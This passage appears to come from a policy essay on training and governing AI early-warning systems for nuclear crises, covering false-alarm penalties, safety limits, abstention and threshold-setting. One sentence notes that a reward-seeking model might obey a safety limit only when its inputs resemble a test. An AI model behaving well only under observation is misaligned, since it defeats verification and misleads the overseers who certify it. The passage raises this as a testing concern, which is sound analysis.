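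Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sensibly proposes using these simulations to expose failures in models that might influence decisions, but a good result cannot establish that a model is safe. Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can audit.

### Changing what training rewards

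One remedy is to set an explicit penalty for false alarms. Officials would have to state how much worse they consider a missed attack than a false alarm, and others could challenge their answer. But a penalty has no effect on mistakes that never occur in training. If the data contain no forged orders, even a large penalty for accepting one will not teach a model to reject them.

A penalty for false alarms also allows trade-offs between false alarms and speed. Suppose a system earns one point for every second it saves and loses 1,000 points for each false alarm. An update that saves two seconds on each of 10,000 events but causes ten more false alarms would gain 20,000 points and lose 10,000, so training would favour it.

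Under a separate safety limit, developers would have to keep false alarms below a fixed rate, and no gain in speed could make up for exceeding it. The rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon works in a similar way. Developers would also have to meet a minimum detection rate, because otherwise a system that never gave a warning would pass. If no product met both requirements, the military would have to do without one.

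Such limits are still hard to verify. A system that raised the alarm only when the likelihood ratio exceeded a million would have a false alarm rate below one in a million. By the rule of three, testers would need to see about three million harmless events without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate. A reward-seeking model might also keep to the limit only when its inputs resembled a test.

Developers could also let the system abstain and refer uncertain cases to an officer. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for either mistake, the system should abstain whenever it estimates the chance of attack at between 10 and 90 percent. With no penalty, it could abstain every time, and if examiners counted every abstention as a failure, it would learn never to abstain. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues offered models a "none of the above" option, which the models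 chose in 12 of 64 answers about crises. Most of the alternatives they proposed resembled a listed option with conditions attached, so these answers did not simply reveal hidden uncertainty.

Abstention helps only if an officer has the time and independent information to make a better judgment than the system. Otherwise, the system would hand over the hardest cases when the officer is least able to judge them.

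Someone other than the users should set the alarm threshold, because users have their own reasons to move it. Officers tired of false alarms might raise it, while a commander judged on reaction time might lower it. An outside office could approve thresholds in advance for peacetime and for a crisis, much as Carl Walske's committee set limits on the risk of accidental detonation. Deciding whether a false alarm or a missed attack is worse is still a political judgement, so elected leaders should approve the office's choices.

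This works best when the model reports only the strength of the evidence, and a simple, separate program compares it with the approved threshold. Officials can then change the threshold without retraining the model, and engineers can check the small program thoroughly. It is much harder with a language model that gives advice in sentences. When the model writes that an attack is "likely", it has already applied a threshold from its training, which no official may have approved.
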